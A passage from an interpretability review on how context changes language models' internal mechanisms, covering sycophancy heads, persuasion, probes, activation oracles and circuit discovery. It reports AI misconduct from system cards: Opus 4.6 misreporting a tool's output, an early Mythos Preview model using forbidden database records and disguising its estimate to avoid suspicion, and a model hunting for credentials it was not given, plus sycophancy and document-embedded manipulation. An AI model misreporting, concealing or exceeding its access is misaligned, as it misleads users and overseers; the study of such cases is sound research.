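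Simple copying is another possible explanation. The experimenters began the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", the same words as the user's opinion, so an induction head could continue it with "B". To test this, Chen and colleagues had the user describe the wrong answer without using its letter or any of its words, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Eight also matched when the questions had no options, and again when the user objected only after the model had first answered. These heads therefore seem to carry information about which answer the user favours, however the user expresses it.

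A user can also express doubt without suggesting an answer. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads were the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of pressure uses a distinct set of heads, several of which carry the model's original answer and apparently suppress it. But the two sets overlap far more than chance would predict, since Llama has 544 heads in these layers and two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average.

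### What redirects attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, come closest to answering the question the cosine graph left open. They placed a passage arguing for a wrong answer before the four options of a factual question, and used a neutral sentence in its place as the control. They tested models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families and kept only the questions that every model answered correctly with the neutral sentence. For each model, they then selected the questions where the passage made it switch to the wrong answer.

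In each model, one or a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama, head 24 of layer 17 mattered most. Restoring its whole output from the control run raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.28 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern, with the information at each position left unchanged, raised it by 42.10 points. Nearly nine tenths of the increase therefore came from where the head attended, which a graph with frozen attention would have treated as fixed.

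These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction in the option tokens' vectors largely determines which option the heads attend to. Adding this direction to an option's vector made the model choose that option more often. Earlier heads read key words in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and change the options' values along this direction.

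Chen and colleagues found the user's influence at the last position, which supplies the query, while Sun and colleagues found it at the options, which supply the keys. The order of the text could explain the difference. A passage or opinion can change the model's internal states at the options only if it comes before them. In Chen and colleagues' two-turn conversations, the opinion came after the options, so it must have affected the answer in another way. Moving the same opinion from before the options to after them would show whether the location of its influence also changes.

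Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to how these heads compute their keys. On new questions, it raised accuracy with the misleading passage by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their correct answers when the passage was absent. In a second task, the models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to favour it. A similar correction lowered the rate at which they chose that document by 28.75 to 47.06 percentage points. It also changed 18% to 32% of choices when no document contained such an instruction, so the heads that respond to manipulation evidently help with ordinary choices too.

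The work on open models shows that a suggestion can redirect attention and that researchers can find the heads involved, but it doesn't establish why Haiku attended to the 4. Chen and colleagues excluded questions that need several steps of calculation, and the models in both studies had to give short answers rather than write out their reasoning.

Other studies give less direct evidence. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads in Gemma-3 whose activity best predicts sycophancy attend mainly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that heads that affect sycophancy also tend to affect lying. In three models, the effects of patching each head on the two behaviors had correlations of 0.49 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues object that this search compared correct opinions with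 incorrect ones, so it probably found heads that respond to whether a statement is true, not to what the user believes.

### Agreement on facts and on opinions

Giving in on a fact and adopting a user's opinion may involve different internal activity in a model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the two in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each conversation, the user either made a false claim, which the assistant corrected, or stated a strong opinion, on which the assistant took a neutral position. The user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study wrote the next reply. Both kinds of conversation used the same phrases, so the wording of the pushback can't explain a difference between them.

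For each kind, Baez and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to distinguish replies that gave in from those that did not. They then tested each probe on the other kind. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a random reply that gave in higher than a random reply that did not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model and test | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions |
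|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The probes transfer well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The directions that separate the average states of the two kinds of reply are also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity +0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). In Gemma, adding or subtracting either direction while the model wrote its reply changed the rate of either kind of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the matching direction changed the rate by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions, while the other kind's direction changed it by only 11 and 19.

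The probes read the model's state at the end of its reply, when it had already agreed or held its position. They may therefore detect the wording of agreement as well as whatever led to it, and that wording could differ between facts and opinions. The steering results are better evidence of a cause, but they are weakest for facts in Llama. Treating facts and opinions separately still helps in practice. With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues could lower the rates in Llama only to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without getting too many unclear replies. Using both directions, each with its own strength, lowered them to 9% and 7%.

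## Two surprising responses traced in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers who traced the cosine problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a clear guess about what they would find. Anthropic has since used similar tools to investigate unexpected behaviour in a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes one case in which it misreported a tool's result and another in which it answered English messages in other languages. Anthropic used an attribution graph to study the first case. The evidence for the second comes mostly from a language model trained to describe internal states in words.

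### The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491

An automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a software tool's output. When the output was wrong or surprising, the model typically claimed the tool had returned the expected result. In the example Anthropic analysed, the correct answer to a simple arithmetic question was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result.

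The answer of 491 is correct, so the fault is in how the result was reported. An honest reply would have included both numbers and the fact that they differ. The actual reply could make a user think that two separate calculations had agreed.

Anthropic's later account of the case, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), adds that the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons. The prompt also told the model to report results accurately. The model may have treated the secrecy as a reason not to quote the tool. Repeating the conversation without the statement about hidden outputs would show whether it mattered.

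Anthropic first examined the conversation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream at one layer as a combination of a few active features. Some of these features were related to bugs and deception, which raised the question of whether the model was lying on purpose. The researchers then computed an attribution graph for the reported answer.

The graph contains two competing routes, one from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool result and the other from an "ends in 91" feature at the user's question. The "ends in 91" feature was active before the model called the tool, so the model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both places, but more strongly to the question.

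The tool result came too late to change the answer the model had already stored, so both numbers were available when the model replied. This resembles the conflict between a prompt and a learned fact, except that the model had calculated that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

The graph doesn't explain why the model attended more strongly to the question. Like the graphs for Haiku, it is also a hypothesis about the real model. A direct test would block attention to the question as the model answers, or suppress the "ends in 91" feature, and check whether the model then reports 492.

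### Deception features after the answer

The order of events matters for the question of lying:

| Place in the conversation | What the researchers found there |
|---|---|
| The user's question | a feature for a number that ends in 91 |
| The tool result | a feature for a number that ends in 92 |
| Just before the reported answer | attention to both numbers, no reference to deception |
| The reported answer and the text after it | features and descriptions related to deception and false information |

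Features that became active only after "491" can't have caused the model to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

This rules out the deception features as the cause of the answer, but it doesn't rule out an intention to mislead. The sparse autoencoder covered only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and may have no feature for a plan to mislead. Training could also produce a habit of misreporting tools that involves no internal representation of deception.

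The deception features became active too late to explain why the model chose 491, but early enough to affect the rest of its reply. The model could still have told the user that the tool had returned a different number, and the order of events does not justify its failure to do so.

Anthropic gives two more reasons to think the model recognised its report as false. An activation oracle, the kind of describing model used in the language case, produced phrases about a manipulative response when applied to the token after "491". When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

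Both observations are weaker evidence than they seem. The oracle also described "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 is the right answer to the user's question and is false only as a report of the tool's output. Users also ask "are you sure?" after correct answers, so the simulated messages need to be compared with those from conversations in which the tool did return 491. Another control would be to attribute the false report to a different assistant. If the same features became active, that would show that the model detects a false statement regardless of who makes it.

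### Replies in Russian to English messages

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example, the model answered in Russian after a distressed user wrote in the middle of the night that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka.

The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka", which seemed the obvious cause, to "champagne". A feature for Russia had become active at "next", the sixth word of the message, well before the drink was mentioned. Anthropic used an activation oracle to find out more about the model's state at that point.

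*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced these models as a general way to ask questions about another model's internal states. An oracle is a language model with additional training that lets it take internal vectors as input alongside ordinary text. The version used on Opus 4.6 does not answer questions. It works as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 reads the text, and the researchers save its residual stream at one token, from a middle layer.
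2. They insert this vector into the oracle's prompt, in the place where the vector for an ordinary token would go.
3. The oracle writes 256 tokens about what the vector represents, such as the language of the text, the role of a word or the likely continuation.

The oracle receives the vector but not the original text. After a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", it described a children's rhyme that would probably end with a rabbit. In the Russian case, at the word "next", it wrote that the text "opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described broken English that someone had probably translated from Russian.

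Anthropic then applied the oracle to every token of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched its descriptions for language names. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote anything in it. The descriptions almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the oracle was not naming languages at random.

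These results show that the model represented a language early, but not how that representation led to the reply, or whether it did. The early "Russian" could have caused the switch, or something else in how the model processed the message could have caused both. All five conversations ended in a switch, so similar English messages that received English replies are needed to check whether the same representation is also common when the model doesn't switch.

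The descriptions led the researchers to a probable cause in training. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found data of this kind. A model can predict the reply in such examples better if it picks up faint signs of the user's original language. Training on them would explain why the model looks for these signs and chooses a language based on the wording of the message. Retraining without the faulty examples would test how much of the language switching they caused.

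### Descriptions that may be invented

An activation oracle's output is fluent even when it is wrong. The statement that the distressed message "opens with Russian" is false, since the message opens in English. It is evidence only that the vector had something to do with Russian.

The oracle might also have guessed the user's language itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a vector and answer from that text. In the Russian case, it could have done this with part of the English message. The risk is greater here because Anthropic trained the oracle from an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have had the same tendency to infer from English messages that the user was a foreign speaker. The Russia feature found by the sparse autoencoder is better evidence on this point because it does not depend on a language model's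 interpretation.

A concept's absence from an oracle's descriptions is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a vector contains from what an oracle can describe, and reports blind spots for particular concepts. In the tool case, the absence of deception from the descriptions before "491" is therefore weaker evidence than its presence afterwards.

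Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, make the descriptions easier to test. They consist of two language models. A verbaliser turns an internal vector into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

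variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always reconstructing the average vector scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbaliser is the same kind of tool that the Opus 4.6 system card calls an activation oracle, so the May paper explains and extends the earlier findings but does not independently replicate them.

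A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. Before the main training, the two models learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries gave the verbaliser its readable style and possibly some of its biases. The finished verbalisers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. They describe general themes more accurately than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. The persistent references to one language in the five conversations are therefore more credible than any single sentence about the user.

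The researchers also used the reconstructor to test causes. In the carrot rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and converted both versions into vectors. They then added the difference to the model's residual stream at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the verse with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

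A second edit is more persuasive because it didn't name the new answer. The model had to give a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at one token of the system prompt, odd answers became much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

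The same procedure could settle the open question in the language case. Researchers could change "Russian" to "English" in the description at an early word of the message, add the difference at that word, and see whether the model replies in English.

### Writing 48 after calculating 24

During training, Opus 4.6 also gave answers that its own reasoning had just shown to be wrong, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing." In one geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² and then wrote 48. It wrote complaints about the mistake in capital letters, suggested that a demon might have possessed it, and still gave 48 as its final answer.

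The cause in this case was mainly training, which had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the problem's label was wrong. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. At one token of the problem, the activation oracle's output included "the standard answer is 48".

The problem's wording triggers the memorised answer, 48. This is not a context effect, because the wording isn't misleading and nothing around the problem suggests 48. Context could still make the error worse, since each "48" in the model's reasoning could make another more likely through contextual entrainment. Replacing the earlier "48"s with a neutral word would show how much they contribute.

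In both answer thrashing and the tool case, the model answered with a number that became active while it read the problem, instead of one that arrived later. This gave the right answer in the tool case, where the tool returned a wrong number, but a wrong answer in the triangle problem, where the early number was a memorised error and the model's own reasoning later produced the correct one.

Anthropic also found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during answer thrashing, and estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. The feature is not specific to answer thrashing, since it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress. Its activity does not show that panic caused the wrong answers or that the model felt anything.

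Anthropic has since revised its explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports answer thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers. Wrong labels can't explain all of these cases, so the more general cause may be that the model has memorised sequences of text. The behaviour appears in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts.

### Similar cases in later models

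The Mythos Preview card also describes a case in which signs of concealment appeared before the misleading act. An early version of the model was not supposed to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to make its estimate look less suspicious.

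No concerning features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the interval. This order supports a deliberate cover-up, as does the model's written reasoning, where it wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In the 491 case, by contrast, the deception features became active after the false report.

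A feature may not promote the action it describes, even if it is active at the right time. In another conversation, the model searched the computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model became much less likely to search, often because it refused to go on. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. Without a similar test, we can't tell whether the deception features in the 491 case discouraged Opus 4.6 from correcting its report or pushed it towards a correction it never made.

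Anthropic's more recent work has moved towards monitoring many conversations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers automated monitoring of internal activity, including signs that the model knows it is being graded. Steering against these signs changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. This result is causal evidence about a general tendency, whereas the attribution graph for 491 is a hypothesis about how the model reached one particular answer.

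### Reading words the model might say later

The Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic published in July 2026, reads internal states without asking a language model to describe them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as a refinement of the logit lens, which reads every layer as if it stored information in the same form as the last. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier state into the form used at the end:

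lens output = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the residual stream at one position, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The matrix J gives the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final states at the same position and all later ones. The researchers calculated J for each layer from 1,000 prompts. Without J, the formula is the ordinary logit lens.

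Because J includes later positions, the lens can show words that the model is inclined to say at any later point, not just as the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. The lens can't produce a made-up sentence about the user, but in its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because J is an average over many prompts, it can also miss what a state does in a particular prompt.

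Researchers can also use the lens to swap two concepts inside a model. They measure how far a state extends along the directions for two words, swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Swapping "Russian" and "English" while the model reads the distressed message would be another test of whether the early representation determines the language of the reply.

### What people outside Anthropic can check

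Anthropic built Opus 4.6, developed the tracing tools and chose which conversations to publish. The analyses of 491 and 48 each cover a single transcript, and the published diagram of the tool case is simplified and built around two features. The graph, the sparse autoencoder and the verbal descriptions agree, which makes the explanation more plausible, but only people with access to the model's weights can repeat the measurements.

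Outsiders can give Opus 4.6 a faulty tool and count how often it misreports the result, but they can't reproduce the original conversation exactly because the system prompt is redacted. They also can't test the early versions that switched languages, because Anthropic did not release them. If Opus 4.6 did misreport a result again, that would confirm the behaviour but not its cause, since a different internal process could produce the same false report.

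The methods are easier to check than the cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, and Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone run trained verbalisers on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion. Researchers could give one of these open models a tool that returns 492 and look for the same misreport. If they find it, they could use activation patching to replace the states at the question with those from a question whose answer is 481. A model that relies on its early answer should then report 481, even though that is neither the tool's output nor the answer to the question it was asked.

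## Internal parts whose role changes with the context

Researchers name the parts of a model after what they see them do, such as memory heads, opinion heads and deception features. They usually choose the name using one kind of prompt, then use it to interpret the same part on other prompts, where it may not fit, even within one model. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for example, the heads that carried a survey answer forward worked against it once the system prompt changed. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such names still apply when the context changes.

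### A probe for factual answers

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from a model's internal state. It computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the residual stream at one position, w is a direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until 1/(1 + e^−score) is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the others. A trained probe costs almost nothing to run, so a probe for factuality looks like a cheap lie detector.

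Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question they wrote "Yes" into the model's reply in one run and "No" in another, and read the residual stream at that word. The probe learned to tell true answers from false ones on 90% of the general questions. To measure how well it separated them elsewhere, they used

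margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

In an invented example, the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, so that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now rates the false answer as more factual.

This reversal is easy to produce. The user announces that it is "opposite day", and the model then answers two questions wrongly on purpose. On questions the probe was not trained on, the margin shrank after the announcement and then became negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3-14B.

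The obvious explanation is that the probe had found something other than factuality, perhaps the answer the assistant is supposed to give, which is true in ordinary prompts but false on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as factual. They used this stricter probe for the main experiments.

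### The same direction after a conversation

The researchers then placed longer conversations before the questions. One, already published, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The model's own accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
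|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's margin followed the same pattern. It changed little for general facts but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The scoring counts "No" as the true answer when someone asks the model whether it has conscious experiences. That assumption is open to dispute, but the chakra questions gave the same result.

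Because the answers and the margin reversed together, the stricter probe may still have followed what the model was ready to assert; the opposite-day examples did not rule this out. Whether or not it did, a lie detector built on the probe would fail, because it would rate a false claim as factual just when the model had started to make it. The answers and the margin did separate once, when Lampinen and colleagues followed the chakra conversation with a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions partly recovered but did not become positive. The margin on general facts fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

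Choosing another layer doesn't avoid the problem, because the reversal appeared at around layer 25, about as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Another method, which finds a direction without labelled answers, was even less reliable. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

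### Replayed scripts and stories

The researchers replayed both conversations from scripts written elsewhere, as if Gemma had produced its side. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin changed in a similar way. Part of this follows from how a transformer works. Its internal states depend on the tokens in the prompt, not on who wrote them, so replaying Gemma's own words would recreate the states it had when writing them. The new finding is that words from another source have a similar effect.

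Lampinen and colleagues explain the reversals as role play. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A lasting change in what the model knows would not reverse with every message.

Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly moved when the user asked for science fiction and the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name. This fits the role-play explanation, because an assistant that writes fiction on request has not claimed that the fiction is true. But the stories also differed from the conversations in content and number of turns. Putting the chakra dialogue word for word inside a story would isolate the effect of marking it as fiction.

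### Steering that changes sign

A probe only reads the model's state. To test whether a direction affects answers differently as a conversation develops, the researchers trained another probe to predict whether "Yes" or "No" was correct from the model's state at the position just before the answer. They then added the probe's direction to the model's state, a method called steering.

With no conversation in the prompt, steering pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakra questions, as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "No". On the consciousness questions, steering pushed the model in the same direction with and without the conversation. An investigator who had tested only the consciousness questions would have concluded that steering was safe to use in long contexts.

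The experiment used a different direction at a different position, so it doesn't show that the earlier factuality direction causes anything. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations and did not identify which parts of the model produce the reversal. They suggest that sparse autoencoder features may have the same problem, but did not test any.

### The same heads reading another fact

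A conversation changes many things at once, but Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed only the task. Each prompt states whether there are links from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asks whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another asks whether there is a direct link from A to C. If only the first two links exist, the answer to the first question is "yes" and the answer to the second is "no", although the facts are the same.

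The experiment measured one part's influence on another by shifting an attention head's output a fixed distance along a chosen direction and recording the response later in the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on a second was −0.0145 under the path instruction and +0.0010 under the direct-link instruction. Its influence on a third head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The pattern of influence also changed with the task in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-H1-7B.

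Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence changes more between tasks than importance does, where importance is how much each part matters for the answer. This comparison is weak because one late point in the residual stream makes up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance profile, so changes in the heads could hardly alter that profile. When they compared only the heads, importance changed more than influence in two of the four models.

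Their strongest experiment leaves the written instruction alone. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the prompt said to read fact 1, and they edited the model's state before an early layer:

new state = state + (average state under "read fact 2" − average state under "read fact 1")

They applied the edit from the word that names the fact to the end of the prompt. When the instruction was to read fact 2, they made the opposite edit. They computed the averages from prompts in which both facts had the same truth value, so the difference between the averages could not simply encode a particular answer.

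The edit switched the answer on all 512 test prompts per model where the two instructions required different answers. It preserved the correct answer on another 512 where both instructions required the same one. Two random edits changed no answers.

The later heads changed what they responded to. The researchers switched each fact between absent and present and measured the change in each head's output as a share of its total response to all three facts. After the edit, fact 2's share rose by 97.1 percentage points in one of Gemma's heads and by 91.8 points in one of Qwen's, although the prompt still contained the instruction "read fact 1". Someone who had studied only unedited prompts with that instruction might have called either head a "fact 1 head".

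The label "responds to the requested fact" would have been correct both before and after the edit. A label can therefore fail because it is too specific, even when the head keeps doing the same job. Neither head explains the answer by itself, since restoring either one's output to its value from before the edit recovered at most 1.6% of the shift in the logit difference.

Context also matters more in some models than in others. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett measured how pushes at one head affect a later head, with and without the edit. They used these measurements to predict how the later head would respond to a changed fact at the earlier one. Using the measurement from the matching condition instead of the average of the two conditions reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, where a description that ignored the edit was almost as accurate.

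### A neuron's direct and full effects

An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, but the effect can differ between contexts. Multiplying that vector by the matrix that produces the logits gives the neuron's direct effect, which leaves out any response from later layers. To find the full effect, an investigator changes the activation and lets all later layers compute as usual.

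Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, had three Qwen3 models pick a number from a range. Every number in the range is a valid answer, so the task measures preference rather than correctness. In each model, they chose one neuron and recorded how a small change in it affected the log probability of each first digit from 1 to 9. They did this for seven ranges and compared the resulting patterns by cosine similarity.

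The neuron's direct effects were almost identical across ranges, with average similarities of 0.993 to 0.998, which is nearly inevitable because its vector never changes. The full effects had average similarities of only 0.53 to 0.78, so a label based on the direct effect would miss much of what the neuron does. For numbers from 21 to 40, later layers cancelled about two thirds of the direct effect in one test. When Huang and Liu held the later MLPs' outputs fixed, 60% to 85% of the difference between contexts disappeared. They did not repeat this with other neurons, so later MLPs may reshape many neurons' effects in this way, not just this one's.

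In one case studied in more detail, Qwen3-4B was asked for an integer from 1 to 30 and chose 17. Raising the neuron's activation just before the answer made the model choose 15 instead. The model wrote "1" first in both cases, so the edit had to affect the second digit through internal states saved from the earlier position. The edit lowered the difference between the logits of "7" and "5" from +0.39 to −0.03.

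Part of the effect passed through the attention heads of layer 33. Huang and Liu replaced the output of head 26, and separately the outputs of the other 31 heads, with values that carried less of the edit:

| Replaced output | Immediate change in M | Final change in M | Final change, MLPs of layers 34 and 35 held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | +0.022 | +0.153 | +0.033 |
| The other 31 heads | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.031 |

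The two replacements make the same immediate contribution, but replacing head 26 has a final effect more than four times as large. Nearly all of that gap comes from how the last two MLPs respond, so the immediate contribution is a poor guide to which heads matter.

The change from 17 to 15 was also unusual. Huang and Liu selected this prompt because it was the only one of eighteen where an edit changed the preferred number, and 17 had only a narrow lead on it. On a differently worded prompt, a slightly larger edit lowered M by a similar amount, from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. They then tried twelve new wordings, but only one met their conditions, which included the model answering 17 before the edit. With that wording, the last two MLPs again produced most of the gap between head 26 and the others, and the answer again stayed 17.

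A neuron can control a choice without explaining it, because the neuron may carry little of the effect that an instruction normally has on that choice. When Qwen3-4B was asked for a number from 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. In another test, with numbers from 1 to 30, the researchers swapped the neuron's natural values between an ordinary request and one asking for equal probabilities. On average, this moved the model's preferences less than 2% of the way towards those under the other instruction.

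### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers can also think a mechanism has changed when it has not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words in the prompt were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, as induction heads do. The five conditions were four levels of word frequency and a mixed sample. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

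The search method ACDC starts with every connection in the model. It replaces one connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. It then tests the next connection with the earlier deletions still in place. If either of two routes is enough to produce the output, the search can delete one but must then keep the other. A tiny difference in the inputs can determine which one it keeps.

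Most of the difference between the circuits found for different word frequencies came from the search itself, as in the repeated searches for entrainment heads. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency levels had an average overlap of 0.37, measured as the connections two circuits share divided by all the connections in either. Two searches at the same level produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.39.

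Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections found in only one condition to those found in all five and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others, so connections found only with rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

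Such a test is only convincing if it can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention and the table on MLPs, and all six went through the same tests:

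| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of the gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Copying or memorised table | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

This is the best evidence against every context having its own mechanism. Across the five Pythia models, 81% to 97% of the gain carried over. The connections found in all five conditions form a strictly shared core, which does poorly alone, with only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of what the full circuits added to that core. Keeping only the connections that appear in every context can therefore discard most of a stable mechanism.

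The testing method also affects how complete a circuit appears. Some studies keep all of a selected part's outgoing connections, not just the selected ones. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the strictly shared core by 85 percentage points, which would have made a badly incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

The reply is limited because it varies word frequency, a mild change of context that leaves the task the same, whereas the instructions in Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts change the task. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but the study covers only one family of small models. It also compares only the connections, not what passes through them.

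The same internal parts can carry different signals in different contexts. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using sentences in which the model must work out who received something. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller differences in wording. Across languages, the same heads often took part but received language-specific signals. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also sorted prompts for this task into clusters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two name orders shared a cluster, while passive sentences and prompts with three people each formed their own. Clusters alone don't establish separate mechanisms, but Makou and colleagues' transfer test would be a good way to check for them.

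### What a general claim would need

Suppose an investigator finds a head that responds when a user suggests an answer. The head might detect suggestions in general, but it might also respond to whichever option the prompt mentioned last, or to the option the model is about to choose. More prompts of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. The investigator needs contexts where these explanations predict different responses, such as a suggestion followed by a neutral mention of another option, or a suggestion that the model rejects.

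The investigator should set some contexts aside while finding and labelling the head, and use them to test the label only once it is fixed. These contexts should differ in more than the questions asked, as the factuality probe's failure after the chakra conversation shows. For the suggestion head, they might include long conversations, a different system prompt and a second language.

Each of these contexts needs its own causal test. The investigator would patch the head's output between a prompt with the suggestion and a matched control, and record the size and sign of the change in the logit difference. Counting changed answers is less informative, because Huang and Liu's edit had similar effects on two prompts but changed the answer on only one. The patched values should come from real prompts, because an extreme artificial value can control the answer without explaining ordinary behaviour.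 If the effect changes sign between contexts, the head's label should state when it applies or be replaced with a different description.

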